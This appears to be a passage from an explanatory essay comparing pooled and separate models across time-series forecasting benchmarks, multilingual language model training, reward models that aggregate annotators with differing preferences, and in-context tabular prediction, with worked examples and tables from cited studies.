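The proof uses a lookup table for g, which finds a history and returns the forecast for it. This works even if the series don't resemble one another. A polynomial or another flexible function can also pass through the same finite set of points. Two series with identical histories always get the same forecast, because a separate method uses only the history to fit its function and make its forecast, so no history has two different forecasts.

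The proof fails for regression in general, because two groups can have the same inputs and different outcomes. For example, suppose a model predicts sales of ice cream and umbrellas from the temperature alone. On a hot day, ice cream sales should be high and umbrella sales low, but a single function of temperature gives the same prediction for both. If each product's past sales are also inputs, the predictions can differ, so a long history acts much like a group attribute. A table with one row per patient usually has no comparable input, so the result does not help with the earlier groups with slopes of +1 and −1.

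The lookup table also shows only that some g can reproduce the separate forecasts, including all their mistakes. It does not show how training would find a good g.

### Why pooled forecasters need a longer memory

The proof doesn't cover models that use only the last few values of a series, as most forecasting models do. Two series can have the same last few values but differ earlier, so that separate models would give them different forecasts, while a pooled model would have to give both the same forecast.

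Suppose two series are equally long. Each value in series A is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1. Series B follows the same rule, but with −0.9 in place of 0.9. After a value of 10, the best forecasts are 9 for A and −9 for B. A pooled linear model that uses only the latest value has a coefficient of zero, so it always forecasts zero, with an average squared error of about 5.3.

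If the model is also given the second-latest value, it can forecast the next value as 0.81 times that one. This works for both series because 0.9² and (−0.9)² are equal. The squared error falls to 1.8, compared with 1 for separate models. Adding earlier values doesn't improve a linear model any further. A nonlinear model can do better with a longer history, because it can use that history to detect whether the series tends to keep or flip its sign, and then apply the right coefficient.

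### Complexity and the number of series

The second part of the argument concerns variance. Montero-Manso and Hyndman adapt a standard bound from learning theory to K independent series, each with N effective observations. (N is smaller than the actual number of observations, since neighbouring values carry overlapping information.) If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

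average error on new data < average training error + √[ (C + ln(2/δ)) / (2NK) ]

The complexity C of a pooled model chosen from |J| candidate functions is ln|J|. If a separate method chooses among |H_i| functions for series i, then C = Σ ln|H_i|, because choosing a function for each series means choosing one combination from all the possible ones. With K series and three candidates for each, there are 3^K combinations.

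Suppose there are 1,000 series with 50 effective observations each, δ is 5%, and every coefficient can take 11 values.

| Method | Coefficients in total | Possible gap between new and training error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, 3 coefficients each | 3,000 | 0.27 |
| Pooled model, 3 coefficients | 3 | 0.01 |
| Pooled model, 100 coefficients | 100 | 0.05 |
| Pooled model, 3,000 coefficients | 3,000 | 0.27 |

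With ten times as many series, the gap for the separate models would stay at 0.27, because each new series adds its own coefficients as well as its own data. The gap for a pooled model of fixed size would shrink by about two-thirds. A pooled model can therefore be much more complicated than any separate model and still generalise better.

This bound would apply equally to hospitals or ethnic groups. But while a flexible pooled forecaster can in principle match the training error of separate models, a pooled regression can't if the groups follow different relationships and the inputs don't reveal the group. The bound also concerns the average over all series. For a single series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that a separate model from the same class has the better guarantee. Because the bound describes a worst case, a smaller bound on the gap doesn't ensure a lower error in practice.

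### Results on forecasting benchmarks

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested deliberately simple pooled models on 17 collections of series. They measured error by MASE, which divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a rule that repeats the value from one season earlier. On 617 monthly series from a competition held in the 1980s, a pooled linear model with 25 coefficients did better than standard separate methods, one of which needed about 1,600 parameters for the whole set. The error fell by almost 30% when the model used the previous 13 months instead of the previous 12.

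With enough memory, pooled linear models beat the separate methods on nearly all the collections. On the two exceptions, a set of banking and simulated series and a set of macroeconomic indicators, the pooled model still beat two of the three separate methods. The researchers plotted the test error for every memory length, so the best lengths are known only in hindsight. In most collections, though, the error fell fairly steadily as memory grew. Separate models generally fitted the training data better but lost more accuracy on new data, which is consistent with the bound.

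A harder test combined all 100,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, which range from hourly to yearly. The pooled models used only the last 12 values of each series.

| Method | Error (MASE), one step ahead |
|---|---|
| Separate, ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Separate, exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| Separate, Theta | 0.775 |
| Pooled linear model | 0.928 |
| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
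| Pooled neural network | 0.815 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| Pooled neural network, given the frequency and other features | 0.760 |

Here the plain pooled models did clearly worse than separate models. Twelve values are often too few to tell whether a series is hourly or yearly, or how it behaved earlier. The network caught up once it received the frequency, which is a group attribute, and features summarising the series. Separate networks for each frequency were then unnecessary. But the winning margin over separate ARIMA models was only 0.3%, so this is better evidence that pooling can match separate models than that it beats them.

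Separate models can beat a rigid pooled model even if the groups don't differ. In another experiment, the researchers split the monthly M4 series into ten random groups and fitted a linear model to each. These ten models outperformed a single linear model fitted to all the series. Random groups of thousands of series should differ very little in their relationships, so the gain must have come mainly from the extra flexibility.

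### Models for clusters of series

A compromise is to fit a pooled model to each cluster of similar series. Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, clustered the series several times, into two to seven clusters, and averaged the forecasts. The table gives their results for recurrent neural networks, which process a series one value at a time. Error is sMAPE, a percentage measure that runs from 0 to 200. The separate models use exponential smoothing, except for half-hourly electricity, where they use a related method that handles several seasonal patterns.

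| Data | Separate | One pooled network | Random clusters | Clusters of similar series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 competition | 14.14 | 14.82 | 14.64 | 14.14 |
| M4 competition, monthly | 13.53 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.48 |
| Banking and simulated | 12.18 | 11.47 | 10.81 | 11.10 |
| Electricity, half-hourly | 36.20 | 34.96 | 35.28 | 34.79 |
| Electricity, monthly | 26.49 | 26.76 | 25.69 | 25.64 |
| Wikipedia traffic | 52.54 | 46.52 | 47.03 | 46.99 |
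| Tourism | 15.07 | 15.99 | 16.49 | 16.46 |
| Hospital patients | 17.46 | 19.80 | 19.41 | 19.40 |

The single network beat the separate method on only three of the eight datasets. Clustering similar series beat the single network on six datasets, but random clustering also beat it on five. The results of the two kinds of clustering differed by at most 0.05 points on half of the datasets, so similarity explains little of the gain there. Similarity mattered more for the two competition datasets and for half-hourly electricity.

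Similar series don't necessarily need the same forecasting function. López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023), in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, therefore cluster by forecast error instead:

1. Divide the series into K clusters at random.
2. Fit a pooled model to each cluster.
3. Move every series to the cluster whose model best forecasts a held-out stretch of that series.
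4. Refit the models and repeat until no series moves.

This resembles expectation-maximisation for a mixture of experts, except that each series belongs entirely to one expert. López-Oriona and colleagues report that the method usually forecast better than a single pooled model or separate models. Separate models did about as well when the true patterns were simple and the series moderately long. The number of clusters depends partly on the model class, since more complex models generally lead to fewer clusters. For example, two series that need separate linear models may be able to share a neural network.

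Pooled models have nevertheless done well in competitions. Godahewa and colleagues note that a pooled gradient-boosted tree won the M5 forecasting competition. However, competitions usually rank entries by average error, and a model can have a lower average error than another while predicting many of the individual series worse. In Pesaran and colleagues' study of inflation, pooled forecasts had a lower average error than forecasts from separate models but were less accurate for most price categories.

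### Languages that share one model

Multilingual language models are a much larger test of pooling. Each language is a group, and the text nearly always shows which language it is in, so the same input rarely has conflicting answers in the pooled data. If pooling still hurts performance, the likely causes are limited capacity and how training is divided between languages.

Training one model on several languages can improve its performance on each of them, because languages share words, grammar and facts. It can also reduce performance, because training on one language changes parameters that the model uses for the others. Researchers call the loss in performance from adding languages to a model of fixed size the "curse of multilinguality".

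Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in 774 training runs. They first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language. Then they counted how many tokens a model trained equally on that language and a second one needed to reach the same loss on the first:

transfer score = (84 − tokens needed, in billions) / 42

A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens has seen 42 billion in the first language, so the second neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If 63 billion are enough, the score is 0.5. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for other pairs, so interference was more common than help. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how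 much it was helped in return. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

They then fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters that learns K languages from D tokens each:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

L∞ is the loss no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The positive exponent of K means that extra languages use up capacity, and the negative one means that each language needs slightly less data of its own when others are present. According to the fitted formula, a model can cover four times as many languages without a higher loss if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer per language.

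This lets us compare one larger model with four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages, a comparison the paper doesn't make. In the table, one of the four separate models counts as one unit.

| | Four separate models | One larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | 4 | 1.4 |
| Parameters used for each token | 1 | 1.4 |
| Training tokens | 4 | 2.74 |
| Training computation | 4 | 3.84 |

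Pooling saves storage and data but hardly any training computation, and the larger model takes more computation to run. The data saving is most valuable for languages with little text. But the formula assumes that every language gets the same number of tokens and that training never has to repeat text, which is unrealistic for those languages.

### Disagreement about the curse

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found little sign that adding languages harms a model's performance. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 of them. When the researchers gave rarer languages a larger share, the loss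 on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute the increase to finite capacity and to the poor quality of much text in rare languages.

The natural proportions make this a weak test of competition between languages, because the 400th most common language adds very little text. The comparison also starts at 25 languages, so it doesn't measure how much performance on English fell from sharing a model with the first 25. Longpre and colleagues instead compared against single-language models and gave all languages equal shares of the training. The two results are compatible if competition depends more on how much training the other languages receive than on how many there are.

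Adding languages reduces performance more in small models. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied the conversion of informal spellings into standard ones. With a model of fixed size, performance fell by about 40% when the model covered 12 languages, and languages did best on average when it covered only two or three. When the total amount of data was also held constant, the fall was 52%. Yet *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 to 1,000 languages would then take the same extra capacity as going from 10 to 100. The same paper still found that adding languages reduced performance in practice, and that this effect depended on data, computation and the method of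 evaluation. Training may fail to find a good shared representation even when one exists, much as with Montero-Manso and Hyndman's function g.

Pooling has shown more benefit in fine-tuning. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics and on writing commands for software tools, using up to ten languages. Adding one other language to English improved results in English in 75% of comparisons, with median gains of 3.4 points in mathematics and 0.9 for commands. As they added more languages, results kept improving in languages with little data and levelled off in the others. The only clear decline was in the smallest model's results on commands, after four or five languages.

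But every language in this experiment had translations of the same exercises. A sum has the same answer in Spanish and Swahili, so the groups shared much of what the model had to learn. Each translation also added training data. The results are good evidence for pooling when the relationship is largely shared, but the experiment didn't test pooling when the relationship differs between groups.

### Separate models for languages

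Direct comparisons between models of equal size often favour a separate model for each language. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), single-language models generally did better than multilingual ones on grammar and on predicting individual sentences. Multilingual training helped most consistently for English and Northern Sámi, the language with the least data. In *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which trains small models on the kind of language children encounter, single-language models also generally did better on a grammar test, except in four languages from the group with the least data. This is the usual trade-off between bias and variance, with limited model capacity adding further bias.

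Both approaches can also start from a pooled model. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with models first trained on many languages and then fine-tuned on one. The fine-tuned models performed better until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, after which the models trained from scratch did better. For a language with less text than that, starting from the pooled model is usually better, though the threshold would probably change with a different multilingual model.

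A study of speech recognition shows the value of starting from a pooled model. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned each of 24 multilingual models on 50 languages together, using about 1.6 hours of speech per language on average. This lowered every model's character error rate, by 16.6 to 53.1 percentage points, and the best model reached 9.5%. On the 12 languages not listed as supported for any of the models, every model had an error rate of at least 46% before fine-tuning, and the best reached 11.7% afterward.

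All of those models had already learned from large amounts of speech in other languages. When Zolkepli trained the same kinds of model from random starting values, their character error rates were at least 60 points higher. But a model that had first learned 40 of the 50 languages learned the other ten no faster. After joint fine-tuning on the 50 languages, the median model's error rate on English, Spanish, French and German rose by 5.7 points.

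Separate experts can keep such changes apart. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) trained experts independently on different sets of languages and combined them at prediction time. FlexOlmo later used a similar approach. Grouping languages by linguistic similarity gave better results in the 2024 paper than clustering the text with an algorithm.

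### People who want different things

Text usually reveals its language, but a request to a chatbot often doesn't reveal what the person wants. Developers train many chatbots with a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. In the standard version, the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r is the score. The model gives each answer one score, no matter who is choosing.

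In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's inputs, including the identity and aims of the annotators who make the comparisons. They prove that standard training on comparisons affected by hidden context ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

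Suppose a question has a brief answer, a detailed one and a very long one. Sixty percent of annotators prefer them in that order. The other 40% rank the detailed answer first, then the very long one, then the brief one. Every pair of answers appears equally often in the training data.

| Answer | Beats brief | Beats detailed | Beats very long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
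| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| Very long | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

The reward model gives the detailed answer the highest score, even though most people like the brief answer best. Adjusting an answer's score can reduce the loss until the answer's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so its predicted total is also higher. The scores must therefore follow the same order as the totals in the last column.

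The result depends on which answers the developer includes. Without the very long answer, the brief one would win 60 to 40. Borda count also does not measure how strongly people feel, so an answer that slightly pleases most people can outrank one that spares a minority serious harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators could gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters sometimes can.

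A larger reward model with the same inputs would learn the same ranking because, as in the ice cream and umbrella example, identical inputs come with different choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that people may disagree. In their experiments, avoiding answers whose scores might be very low made chatbots harder to trick into harmful replies. The method detects disagreement but doesn't identify which users hold which view.

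*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) estimates a separate reward model for each latent group of annotators by expectation-maximisation, then trains a single chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. Because everyone still shares one chatbot, people who want opposite things can't all get their first choice, as with worst-group training.

Conditioning the reward model on the user's past choices can avoid the compromise. Suppose that people in the example choose according to their group's ranking 80% of the time. Before making any choices, a user has a 40% chance of belonging to the group that wants detail. This rises to 73% after the user picks a detailed answer over a brief one, and to 91% after two such picks. The model can then score answers by that group's ranking.

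Real users don't fall neatly into two known groups. Bi and colleagues point out that personal histories are sparse and selective, that preferences change, and that a user's feedback depends on what the system showed them earlier. For instance, a chatbot that soon gives only detailed answers may never get feedback showing that the user would now prefer brief ones.

### Supplying the group or examples at prediction time

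A language model can also receive the group attribute in its instructions. Zolkepli tested Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that can transcribe speech, on the same 50 languages before fine-tuning. The two smaller versions had character error rates of 40% to 44% when the prompt included the language's name, and 48% to 52% when it didn't. The recordings contain enough information to identify the language, but the models evidently didn't extract it reliably.

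Giving a pooled model a subgroup label can also increase its errors. On a Malay test, the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 8.9% when it detected the language itself and 14.9% when told that the speech was Malay. Malay speakers often mix in English, and with the label Whisper translated the English words instead of transcribing them. The relationship the model had learned for the label didn't match how the speakers used the language.

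Labelled examples are more flexible, because they show the relationship directly. The model's prediction then depends on the new case x and on a set of past cases with known outcomes:

prediction = g(x, examples)

Patients at two hospitals can have identical records but different risks. A single function g can still return different predictions for them if its input includes examples from each patient's hospital, because those examples will differ. Past values serve the same purpose in forecasting. The parameters of g stay fixed, so it adapts only through its input.

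*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, each with its own relationship between inputs and outcome. For a new table, the user supplies the rows with known outcomes together with the rows to predict, and the network makes its predictions without further training.

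Ideally, such a model would perform partial pooling, relying more on the examples as their number grows. The artificial tables act as the prior, so if real groups differ more than the tables did, the model will pull its estimates of their relationships too far towards the shared one.

The choice of examples still matters. If the model is given rows from only the small group, it has little evidence about that group's relationship. If it is given everybody's rows without a group column, it has the same mixture as any other pooled model, and adding rows doesn't resolve the conflict between the groups' relationships. With a group column as well, it can in principle share what the groups have in common and learn where they differ. Whether it does so for a group with 100 rows among 1,000 has to be tested, and a failure would barely change average accuracy over the whole table.
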